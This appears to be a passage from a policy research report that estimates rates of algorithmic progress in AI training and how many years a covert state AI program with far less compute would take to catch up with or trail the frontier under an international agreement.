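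Scher thinks estimates should include distilled models, since developers will by default use existing models to help train new ones. Including them made little difference to the Rosetta Stone estimate, which fell from 6x to 5x. But a covert program can save compute through distillation only if it can download, steal or query a model better than its own.

By the end of the exchange, the two sides were close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, a Chinese model, took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher had predicted that by September 2026 a developer would match it using about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies that the compute needed falls 20x a year. The critic estimated 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies 13x. The critic warned that even 13x would overstate true catch-up progress, but agreed that 3x is too low.

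### How one data set produces 3x, 6x and 60x

A larger study shows how much the answer depends on which models researchers compare. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examines 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Its regression attributes differences in performance to training compute, release date, developer and a remainder specific to each model.

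The release-date component represents improvements that the whole field shared. Between the earliest and latest periods in the data, these improvements had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5, or by about 3.5 a year measured between the periods' midpoints.

Mertens and colleagues also tracked the smallest amount of compute with which any model reached a low fixed score, 15% after correction for guessing. That amount fell 50-fold among ten major developers and model groups, and almost 8,000-fold when the researchers included smaller developers. A model had already passed that score by January 2023, and the data end 26 months later, so these falls amount to about 6x and 60x a year.

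These rates differ so much because models vary widely in efficiency even when they appear at the same time. After adjusting for release date, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in compute efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles of models from the same developers. Choosing the model that used the least compute at each capability level picks out the most efficient models, along with some that specialize in the test and some whose compute estimates are too low. A larger collection of models will usually contain one that used less compute, even if typical methods haven't improved.

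The 60x figure applies to a program that could always match the world's most efficient developer. A program that only kept up with the field's shared methods would progress at about 3.5x. A well-funded state project might fall between the two, since it could study the most efficient open models but would lack some of the knowledge used to build them.

The same regression supports the distinction between catch-up and frontier progress. At the top of the performance range, training compute explained 80–90% of results, and the compute used by the best-scoring models grew nearly 5,000-fold. During this period, efficient methods greatly reduced the compute needed for old capabilities, but they contributed far less to new records.

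### Better algorithms or better data?

Much of what is called algorithmic progress may come from better data. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that few truly algorithmic improvements of recent years had a massive impact, and that better data had a much larger effect than most of them. The estimates above can't settle this because they include any fall in required compute, whatever its cause.

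Epoch AI's review finds the argument plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so progress of 10x a year would make the later model about a million times more efficient. Their designs don't seem different enough to explain a gain that large. Over the same period, developers moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text and synthetic data generated by other models. The review also offers a second explanation, that some improvements save more compute in large training runs than in small ones, as the experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggest.

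*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, tried to separate the effect of better data from that of better model design. The researchers took one published model design and one public data set for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on combinations of them. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, while switching from the oldest design to the newest cut it by a factor of 3.7. Both changes together cut it by a factor of about 15 over the six years, or 1.57 a year.

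The researchers warn that careful filtering may help large models less, because large models have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think many new designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that small experiments can't detect.

*Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates a similar rate from the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s. Because the model size and the data stay the same, improvements must come from better methods. The record implies progress of about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026. Adding a rough estimate for better data raises the rate to about 2.2x.

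But Gundlach disagrees that data quality explains most of the difference. OpenAI trained GPT-2 by going over a small collection of text many times, whereas later developers went over larger collections once. He thinks much of the apparent progress in data came from learning how much data to use and how to use it. He is more sympathetic to Millidge's argument for specialized tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

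These two results are well below 3x a year, but they don't contradict the higher estimates, because both come from very small models and exclude post-training and synthetic data. They are better evidence about where the gains come from than about how fast the compute needed for current capabilities is falling.

The source of the gains matters because methods and data spread in different ways. A researcher who changes jobs can remember a method and use it again, and anyone can learn it once it is published. Data has to be collected, bought or copied. Some of it is free, including all the text collections in the Patel experiment, which a covert program could download before an agreement began.

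Leading companies also use data that isn't public. Epoch AI reports in a review that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data and related work. Part of this goes to reinforcement learning environments, which are artificial tasks that a model practices and is scored on. A covert program would have to build such tasks with its own staff, steal them, or have an existing model generate substitutes. Hiring thousands of experts to write training material would be hard to keep secret. If private data produced much of the recent progress, a program without it would improve more slowly than the catch-up estimates imply, unless it could recover most of the benefit by distilling an open model.

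### The falling price of running a model

The price of using AI is easier to observe than the compute used to train it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software benchmarks, and found that it fell by about 5x to 10x a year. Competition between sellers and cheaper hardware caused part of that fall. After limiting the analysis to open models, which any company can offer, and adjusting for falling hardware prices, the paper estimated that better algorithms cut the cost by about 3x a year.

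Prices per unit of text fell much faster. Scher calculated a median decline of 37x a year and a weighted average of 82x. Newer models often write far more text to answer the same question, so these figures overstate the saving, and the cost of completing a task is the better measure.

The 3x figure is close to the estimate from pre-training, and some researchers treat the match as confirmation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) concludes that training and running costs show the same rate of progress, and combines both in its baseline. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Steven Byrnes lists three similar halving times: eight months for pre-training, seven and a half months for the price of running models, and six months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. These figures describe different quantities, so their agreement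 may be partly a coincidence.

Developers can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed to run a model. They can train a small model on much more data than would be most efficient for training alone. According to *pretraining progress is mostly data*, frontier developers do this on a large scale. Reasoning models often do the opposite and can reach a given score with less training but more compute per answer. A falling price for running models therefore doesn't prove that training them has become cheaper.

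The compute needed for training affects when a covert program can build its own model, and the compute needed to run that model affects how many copies the program can use. A fall in running compute would also weaken the objection that reasoning models only shift the compute burden from training to inference. Epoch AI's *how persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that the burden may not last because the dollar cost of reaching a given capability falls rapidly.

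### Choosing a range of rates

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the fall in compute needed for a given capability at 2–6x. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, puts it at 3–60x. Governments would plan very differently depending on which estimate they used. The wider range is more appropriate for planning around a covert program because it includes catch-up progress and some of the gains from post-training.

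After reviewing the literature, Ho put the rate at about 10x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x. This figure, which he treats as an informal guess, includes post-training. It matches the median of the direct comparisons in the Rosetta Stone paper and is close to the 13x that Scher's critic expected. These estimates draw on overlapping data and in one case on the same researcher, so they don't independently confirm each other, but 10x is still the most defensible central value for catch-up progress.

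Some evidence suggests a slower decline. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does substantially better on MMLU, an older and easier version of MMLU-Pro. In a review, Epoch AI calculates that this improvement is equivalent to the compute needed for a given capability falling by between 2x and 5x a year.

The highest rates are also difficult to sustain. If the compute requirement fell 60x a year for five years, a capability that requires 10²⁷ FLOP today would require about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in under an hour. None of the studies found a fall close to that size for a frontier capability. The 60x rate works best as a severe case over a year or two, while 3x is a plausible low case over longer periods.

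| Algorithmic progress | Compute needed halves every | Reduction after two years | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 7.6 months | 9-fold | Pre-training from 2012 to 2023 (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) |
| 6x a year | 4.6 months | 36-fold | Main estimate from linked benchmarks (Ho, Denain and colleagues) |
| 10x a year | 3.6 months | 100-fold | Ho's best guess, including post-training (Epoch AI) |
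| 20x a year | 2.8 months | 400-fold | Scher's forecast for catch-up progress (MIRI) |
| 60x a year | 2.0 months | 3,600-fold | Scher's weighted average for 2023 to 2025 (MIRI) |

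## Would a small covert program get the full benefit of better algorithms?

The rates in the previous section are for an entire industry with growing budgets and thousands of researchers. A covert program would match them only if new methods saved as much compute in its own training runs as in larger ones, and if it could discover or copy those methods. It would probably fall short on both, though by less than experiments on small models suggest. A reasonable central assumption is that it gets half of the yearly gain on a log scale, so a field-wide rate of 10x a year becomes about 3x.

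### Why some improvements need large training runs

A scale-dependent improvement saves proportionally more compute in large training runs than in small ones. The best-studied example is the move from recurrent networks to transformers. A recurrent network reads a text one piece at a time and carries a summary forward. Before 2017 the leading kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory network). A transformer compares all the pieces of a passage at once, so many processors can work in parallel. Sanderson and colleagues explain that these comparisons also add overhead, so an LSTM can be more efficient for a very small model.

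*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* measured how the transformer's advantage grows. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on the same web text and fitted a curve to the lowest loss that each design reached with a given amount of compute:

L − 1.9 = A·C⁻ᵅ

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. The 1.9 is the loss that even the best possible model would have, because text isn't fully predictable. A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. The fitted α was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

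Setting the two curves equal gives the multiple of a transformer's compute that an LSTM needs to match it. This multiple grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute, so each tenfold increase in C makes the multiple 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the multiple was 7.9x at an easy loss target and 29x at a harder one. The researchers extrapolate to about 77x for the training runs of 2017.

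The second example is how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers published guidance that favored larger models. Under their formula, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much data. Two years later, DeepMind's Chinchilla work showed that model size and data should grow about equally. A formula in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* implies that this correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² and 7 at 10²³. These savings assume that developers had followed the older guidance, and it is unclear how many did.

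### How small the gains are in small models

The same researchers also ran ablations, experiments that change one component of a model at a time to measure its contribution. They tested components such as the optimizer, which adjusts the parameters during training, and the method for telling a transformer where each word stands in a sentence. Most changes saved less than 2x. Together, all the changes since the LSTM saved 7.9x, whereas multiplying their individual savings gives 21.7x. Improvements partly overlap, so combining the savings claimed in separate papers exaggerates progress.

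Adding published estimates for three improvements that the researchers didn't test raises the small-scale total to about 76x, far below the 22,000x gain implied by the trend in Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' data. Scale explains much of the difference. When the researchers extrapolated their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023, the total gain rose to 3,360x. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for 88% of that gain on a log scale.

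Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* turns an earlier version of these results into yearly rates. Between 2017 and 2025, a developer whose training runs grew with the rest of the industry gained 21,400x in efficiency, while one whose runs stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP gained 155x. The larger developer's efficiency doubled about every 7 months and the smaller one's about every 13, so the smaller developer got about half of the gain on a log scale. Nearly all of the 155x came from the transformer, so the smaller developer gained little more after adopting it.

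The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. A series of ever-larger modern transformers becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but it keeps a constant twofold advantage over an ordinary transformer and so shows no yearly progress by that comparison. A covert program that already uses transformers can't get the yearly gain over LSTMs again without more compute.

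A separate project at the University of Chicago reached a similar conclusion. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI (Josephson, 2025), divides improvements into compute-independent ones, which help at any size, and compute-dependent ones, which need large runs. Josephson's team tested both kinds on a reduced version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters. Three compute-independent improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The compute-dependent ones made the smallest models worse, but Sanderson and colleagues report that this harm roughly disappeared as the models grew.

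Josephson estimates that compute-dependent improvements account for perhaps 99% of the historical gain. The figure is rough because his team classified many of the improvements based on the literature instead of testing them at several sizes.

### Why a covert program is not small in this sense

The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* used less than about 10¹⁸ FLOP per run. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would be small compared with the frontier, but it could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, about 35 million times as much as one of those runs. At that scale, the transformer and the Chinchilla correction already save very large amounts of compute.

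DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, shows that a developer can benefit from compute-dependent methods without frontier-scale compute. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, a model of similar ability, took 30.8 million on better chips. Josephson notes that the most important methods DeepSeek used work best at scale. One was a mixture of experts, which divides a model into many parts and uses only a few for each piece of text. The later V3.2-Exp took about a ninth of the compute that the hidden site could supply in 100 days.

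The program would lose part of the benefit from future improvements whose savings keep growing at scales above its own. If the next major design had the same advantage over transformers that transformers had over LSTMs, the frontier would gain 7.8 times as much from it as a program with an R of 200, and about 5 times as much as one with an R of 67. The program would take this loss once for each such design, and the transformer is the only design of that importance in the record.

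All of these figures are uncertain because they rely on extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM comparison extrapolates results from below 10¹⁷ FLOP by five or more orders of magnitude. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the 3,360x total could be anywhere from 485x to almost 36,000x, even if the curves still matched the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, so the difference might be smaller if the LSTMs were better tuned.

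Several findings suggest that a program with fixed compute would keep improving. The gain of 2x to 5x a year between GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b came without more training compute. Epoch AI also observes that AI capabilities recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and suspects that better data was the cause. Some data improvements even help small developers more than large ones. Forethought cites a study in which filtering data helped when compute was low but became less useful as compute grew, until not filtering was best.

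Other evidence suggests that scale matters more than the main experiments imply. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the saving from mixture of experts at a constant 2x, but Forethought cites studies that found savings of 7x at 10²² FLOP and 20x at 10²⁰, with savings that grow with compute. Reinforcement learning, which is used to train reasoning models, probably also depends on scale. A model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, and small models tend to stop improving at a lower level of performance. Nobody has measured this effect cleanly, but a program that can train a model larger than GPT-4 is probably above the scale at which reinforcement learning fails altogether.

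### What an improvement costs to discover

If a covert program can't copy a method, it has to develop one itself, which also takes compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much for 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those inherited from earlier versions. For each one, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments reported in the original paper and recorded the processing speed of the hardware.

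The improvements often took very little compute to develop. All the experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, on a machine with eight chips of a 2016 design. Eight H100s could repeat them in about three and a half hours. Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no training compute because they performed the same mathematics more efficiently, though testing some of them took many chips. The tests of ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

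Barnett then asked how many of the improvements researchers could have developed under a compute limit. Capping total operations at GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out about half, as would capping hardware at the equivalent of eight H100s. He concluded that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that export controls are unlikely to slow it much in rival states.

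But discovering better algorithms is taking more compute and faster hardware. Excluding improvements that needed almost no training, the compute used per improvement grew 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x), and the speed of the hardware used grew 2.1x a year. If these trends continue to 2028, the median improvement will take about 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to 1,000 H100s. Eight H100s would need almost ten years to do that much computation, whereas 1,000 would need 29 days.

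Even at the 2028 level, a large covert program would have enough chips for research. The Plan A scenario's stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents would support 500 median projects at once, or 50 if the program kept nine-tenths of its chips for training. A program with a single site of 10,000 H100s could support at most ten, and running all ten would leave no chips for training.

### Why discovery could still be slower

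Researchers could have found half of the improvements under a cap, but they might have taken longer. Barnett counted only the experiments reported in successful papers, leaving out failed ideas, the earlier research each paper built on, and many of the later tests that confirmed a method at scale. If nine similar projects fail for each one that succeeds, a discovery takes ten times the computing its paper reports, and a program that can run 50 projects at once should expect about five successes from each round. The open side could run 100,000 projects of the same size on 100 million research chips. Many of those would duplicate one another, so the open side wouldn't discover 200 times as much as a covert program using all its chips for research, but it would try far more ideas.

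The count of 36 also gives every improvement equal weight. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the log-scale gain to the transformer alone, and neither of Barnett's caps would have blocked it. A cap that blocks half of the improvements could therefore remove much less than half of the progress, or much more if it blocks a future improvement as important as the transformer.

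Small experiments can also mislead. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a transformer needs. Its developers tested it in 2019 mostly on small models, where memory was not a major concern, and Josephson writes that its value became clear only as models grew. Conversely, Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale. The 2020 guidance on model size was wrong partly because it was based on models that were too small.

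Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how quickly AI could accelerate, disputes that discovery requires large runs. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress has not slowed even though few organizations can afford frontier runs. Josephson accepts part of this but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s. That is a good argument against a university lab catching up, but a much weaker one against a covert state program, which would have thousands of chips or more.

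Scarce compute might also change what researchers look for. Barnett suggests that under strict limits they would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas earlier, and favor methods that help systems with little compute. Those are the methods a covert program needs most. His data can't show how large this effect would be, because they come from a period when leading developers had plenty of compute.

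### Which improvements travel easily

A covert program wouldn't have to discover most improvements itself as long as others published or leaked them. Even DeepSeek, which has a strong research team, had developed only five of the 17 improvements Barnett catalogued for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's true share was probably lower, since developers tend to cite their own work.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a 2026 report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues for the research organization RAND, examines how algorithmic insights could escape from an AI company. It defines these insights as the techniques, methods and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They include methods for training models, refining them afterward and running them, but not raw data or finished models.

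Short insights spread most easily. A new architecture or optimizer may fit into a few lines of code or a brief explanation that an employee can remember and repeat. The 20 experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted said that an idea as valuable as the transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call. The report found no strong relation between an insight's strategic value and how easy it is to protect. Outsiders can also infer some insights from a product. For example, once OpenAI released a reasoning model, every competitor knew that the approach worked.

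Large engineering systems are harder to take. A company's training pipeline may consist of tens of thousands of lines of code written for its own hardware, and its staff may not have written down everything needed to run it. The same is true of the pipelines that collect and filter data. A thief who copied the code would still need engineers to adapt it to different chips and repair it when a run failed. Libraries of training environments are larger still, and a written description of one does not supply the thousands of working tasks it contains.

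*Pretraining progress is mostly data* gives a rough idea of what a program would lose if it received new methods but no new data. In its experiment, newer model designs alone brought gains of 1.24x a year, compared with 1.57x for designs and data together. On a log scale, designs alone brought about 48% of the combined gain. The experiment left out training environments, so the share could be quite different for a current system.

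Even a complete description of a better algorithm helps only a program that can implement it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that a stolen insight is worth little without enough compute, data and engineering talent. A state program would have money and some chips, but secrecy would limit whom it could hire. If a published method failed on its cluster, it also couldn't ask the researchers who developed the method why.

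### How secrecy, theft and a research ban change the flow

When frontier developers publish less, the effect on a covert program depends on whether it gets their methods late or never gets them. Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold each year. If every method reaches the program one year late, it will always need ten times as much compute as an up-to-date developer. If it never gets half of the gain, measured on a log scale, its algorithms will improve only about 3-fold a year, and it will need about 3 times as much compute after one year, 32 times after three and 1,000 times after six.

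Recent practice probably involves some of both. Leading companies keep many methods secret, but Meta and DeepSeek described theirs in enough detail for Barnett to compile his catalogue. A model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can also reveal some of the methods used to build it. As long as capable developers keep releasing open models with technical reports, a covert program has a steady, free source of methods that carries little risk of exposure.

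Theft can shorten the delay. The program gets a working system at once if it steals weights, but stealing methods can improve every model it trains afterward. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival who had obtained it before publication could have applied it to each later generation of its models.

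A single theft is a one-time gain, however. Some insights stay valuable for years and others for only weeks, so to keep up, a program would need continuing access, probably through an insider. The experts rated human spying highly feasible even for less capable attackers. Companies can limit the damage by dividing knowledge among teams so that few people know a complete recipe. The strictest measures, such as restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, would also slow the companies' own work.

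An agreement that stopped open research would have a much larger effect. The covert program would keep every paper, data set and open model it had already collected, and might spend a year or two absorbing them. After that, any further progress would have to come from its own discoveries.

An agreement could instead let open developers continue under supervision, as in Plan A. In Forethought's description of that scenario, the largest training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP now to 10³² in 2035 while algorithmic progress slows. Forethought doubts that progress would slow, because larger runs make scale-dependent improvements more obvious. A covert program could read about each improvement in the companies' published research, but with perhaps 10²⁷ FLOP for a run, it might gain little from a method that becomes useful at 10³⁰.

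### Full benefit, half benefit and own research only

These obstacles lead to three cases for estimating how quickly a covert program's compute needs would fall.

A covert program that got the full benefit of better algorithms would improve at the same rate as the field. This requires openly available methods and data, a skilled team, and training runs large enough for the new methods to work. A well-funded state program that copies open models might come close for a few years, particularly if it also steals from leading companies.

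In the half-benefit case, a covert program gets half of the field's yearly gain on a log scale, so the factor by which its algorithms improve each year is the square root of the field's. Any given reduction in the compute it needs therefore takes twice as long. Forethought's calculation for a developer fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP and the data experiment both give a share close to one half. The agreement is partly luck, because the first result reflects a lack of scale and the second a lack of data, and neither involved a model as large as a covert program could train. Half is still a sensible central case for a program that can read what others publish but can't obtain everything they use.

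In the last case, the program benefits only from its own research. This case applies once an agreement has effectively stopped open research and the program has used up what it had collected. If its researchers found nothing, its rate would be 1x a year, meaning no progress. DeepSeek's five improvements out of 17 suggest roughly what a strong team could do. If each improvement contributed equally on a log scale, such a team alone would achieve about 29% of the field's earlier gain. That may be too high, since DeepSeek's researchers could build on everyone else's work while making their own discoveries.

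| Field's rate before any agreement | Full benefit | Half benefit | Own research only (strong team) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 3x | 1.7x | 1.4x |
| 10x a year | 10x | 3.2x | 2.0x |
| 60x a year | 60x | 7.7x | 3.3x |

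## How many years does a shortage of compute cost?

A covert program with a two-hundredth of the frontier's compute would probably need between two and five years to match today's best open models. If algorithms improve 10x a year, it would need 2.3 years with the full benefit of that progress and 4.6 years with half of it. A program that had to rely entirely on its own research might need decades. These results and the other calculations and tables below are original arithmetic that combines published estimates and shares their weaknesses.

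### The time to a fixed capability

The calculation uses the compute ratio R, the yearly factor of algorithmic progress *a*, and the yearly growth factor *h* of the covert program's compute. A fixed stock of chips gives *h* = 1, and a stock that doubles every year gives *h* = 2.

Suppose that today's best open model took F operations to train and that the covert program can afford F/R. After *t* years, better algorithms have cut the requirement to F/aᵗ, and the program's budget has grown to (F/R)·hᵗ. The program can match the model once its budget equals the requirement:

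(F/R)·hᵗ = F/aᵗ

F cancels out, which leaves (a·h)ᵗ = R. Taking logarithms gives the time to a fixed capability:

t = ln R / (ln a + ln h)

In the Plan A scenario, R is 200. With a fixed stock and progress of 10x a year, the time is 5.30 divided by 2.30, or 2.3 years. The time is 4.8 years if progress is 3x a year and 1.3 years if it is 60x.

Because the formula uses the logarithm of R, large differences in the number of chips make only modest differences in time. Halving the hidden stock always adds 3.6 months of delay at 10x a year and 7.6 months at 3x. Inspectors who seized half of a program's chips would gain only that much time.

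A study by Ho and colleagues linking 38 benchmarks allows a rough check. They measured how much capability rose each year at a fixed training budget. The median gain was about 0.4 units a year, on a scale that places GPT-5 1.05 units above GPT-4. Given the study's average benefit from extra compute, a program with 200 times less compute would score 0.168 × ln 200, or 0.89 units, lower. A program that gained 0.4 units a year would make up the difference in 2.2 years.

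That is very close to 2.3 years, but individual gains in the study ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, which would give a time between seven months and nine years. The check also uses some of the same data as the 10x estimate, so it mainly confirms that the arithmetic is consistent.

### The lag behind a moving frontier

A second formula gives the program's distance from a frontier that keeps advancing. It needs one more number, the yearly growth *g* of the frontier's compute. After *t* years, the frontier's effective compute is F·(a·g)ᵗ and the program's is (F/R)·(a·h)ᵗ. If the program is L years behind, its effective compute equals the frontier's from L years earlier:

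(F/R)·(a·h)ᵗ = F·(a·g)ᵗ⁻ᴸ

Solving for L gives the lag:

L = [ln R + t(ln g − ln h)] / (ln g + ln a)

The table uses an R of 200, a fixed hidden stock and a *g* of 5, the growth rate that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for the most compute-intensive models. It assumes that the program gets the full benefit of better algorithms.

| Algorithmic progress | Years to reach today's frontier | Lag today (years) | Lag added each year | Lag in five years |
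|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.59 | 4.9 |
| 6x a year | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.47 | 3.9 |
| 10x a year | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.41 | 3.4 |
| 20x a year | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
| 60x a year | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.28 | 2.3 |

In every row, the program eventually reaches today's frontier as requirements fall, but the frontier keeps growing and the program falls further behind it. These are the access effect and the performance effect that Pilz and colleagues describe, expressed in years.

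At 10x algorithmic progress a year, a program 1.4 years behind needs 2.3 years to reach today's frontier because its effective compute grows only 10-fold a year, while the frontier's grows 50-fold. By the time it gets there, its lag has grown to exactly 2.3 years. The two formulas always give the same result at that moment, however fast the frontier grows.

A covert program can be only a few years behind the frontier despite having far less compute. The *International AI Safety Report* calculates that growth of 5x a year until 2030 would give the largest models roughly 3,000 times the compute they have now. If the program's hidden stock stayed fixed, R would rise from 200 to about 600,000, but with algorithmic progress of 10x a year the program would be only 3.4 years behind.

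If the frontier's compute grew only 2.5x a year, in line with recent chip sales, the lag at 10x algorithmic progress would start at 1.6 years and reach 3.1 after five. The starting lag is longer because a slower frontier takes longer to build up a 200-fold advantage. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives figures between these two. It multiplies a 1.5x yearly gain in price-performance by 2.5x growth in investment to get 3.75x yearly growth in compute, and assumes 3x algorithmic progress. The lag would then start at 2.2 years and grow by 0.55 years annually.

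Under a full freeze, the time the covert program needs to reach a fixed capability would also be the time it needs to reach parity. If an agreement instead froze only the open side's compute and let everyone's algorithms improve, the program would never catch up. Its lag would rise from 1.4 years to 2.3 years and stay there, because both sides would then advance at the same rate.

### When the program gets only part of the progress

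A program that gets half of the field's yearly algorithmic gain, measured on a log scale, takes twice as long to reach any fixed capability. Its lag also grows faster, because its algorithms improve more slowly than the frontier's. If algorithmic progress is 10x per year and frontier compute grows 5x per year, the program falls behind by 0.71 years each year instead of 0.41.

The next table extends the calculation to programs that must make their own discoveries. The strong-team case assumes the program achieves 29% of the field's log gain, the share suggested by DeepSeek's contribution to its own methods. The last column assumes instead that the pace of research depends on compute.

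| Field's algorithmic progress | Full benefit | Half benefit | Own research, strong team | Own research, square-root pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3x a year | 4.8 years | 9.6 years | 16 years | 68 years |
| 6x a year | 3.0 years | 5.9 years | 10 years | 42 years |
| 10x a year | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 7.8 years | 33 years |
| 20x a year | 1.8 years | 3.5 years | 6.0 years | 25 years |
| 60x a year | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 18 years |

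The square-root rule comes from an economic model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026). In that model, a developer needs four times the research compute to double its pace. The square root of 200 is about 14, so the program would do research about 14 times more slowly than the open field. If the field improved its algorithms 10-fold a year, the program would improve its own by about 18% a year.

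This assumption is very crude, because Gan chose the exponent of one half and did not estimate it. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) fitted a similar relation to five decades of AI research output and found an exponent of 0.2 for computing resources. With that exponent, a 200-fold shortage would slow research by a factor of only 2.9, and the program would need 6.6 years instead of 33 at a field rate of 10x.

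However, the same study gives labor the remaining exponent of 0.8. If the program also had only a tenth as many researchers as the field, its research would be about 18 times slower and the wait would be 42 years. The low exponent for compute therefore helps only a program that can hire nearly as many good researchers as everyone else combined.

How far researchers can make up for missing chips is disputed. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated this with two models and got opposite answers. In the baseline model, labor and compute are strong substitutes, so a program short of chips could compensate by hiring more people. In the alternative, which accounts for the growing demands of frontier-scale experiments, they are strong complements, and extra people barely help. If research then slowed in full proportion to compute, by a factor of 200, the wait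 would be 460 years. This figure is a purely formal result, but it shows how little the evidence constrains this case.

The square-root figures also assume that progress continues at a steady rate. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that it might not, because progress with fixed inputs gradually fades if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Studies of AI software suggest that this would happen if AI systems did not help with the research. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) similarly assume in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that the long-run rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the growth of experimental compute. In their model, a program with a fixed stock of compute would keep improving, but more slowly each year.

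Astral Codex Ten reports an AI Futures Project estimate that a state hiding 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If half of the world's chips do AI research, that share corresponds to an R of 33. The square-root rule then gives times of the same order, 9 years at a field rate of 10x and 18 years at 3x. The comparison is loose, because a decisive advantage requires far more than matching the frontier's level on the day the agreement began.

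### What the lag means in capability

How much a lag in years matters depends on how quickly AI systems improve. One measure of improvement is Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks using the method of Ho and colleagues. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier's score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. At that rate, a two-year lag is a gap of 28 to 30 points.

With compute growing 5x a year, the frontier would gain about 0.57 units a year on the original scale in Ho and colleagues' study, or 1.13 in two years. A covert program two years behind would therefore trail the frontier by slightly more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

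Another measure is the time horizon used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that an AI system completes half of the time. Whitfill and colleagues report that it doubled every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a two-year lag equals six doublings, so the covert program could complete only tasks 1/64 as long. If the frontier model could do tasks that take a programmer 16 hours, the program's model could do tasks that take 15 minutes.

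A more direct conversion gives a smaller difference. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, to separate the effect of compute from that of better algorithms. They found that the time horizon is proportional to training compute raised to the power of 0.454. A model trained with 1/200 of the compute but equally good algorithms would therefore manage tasks about 1/11 as long, or roughly an hour and a half instead of 16 hours.

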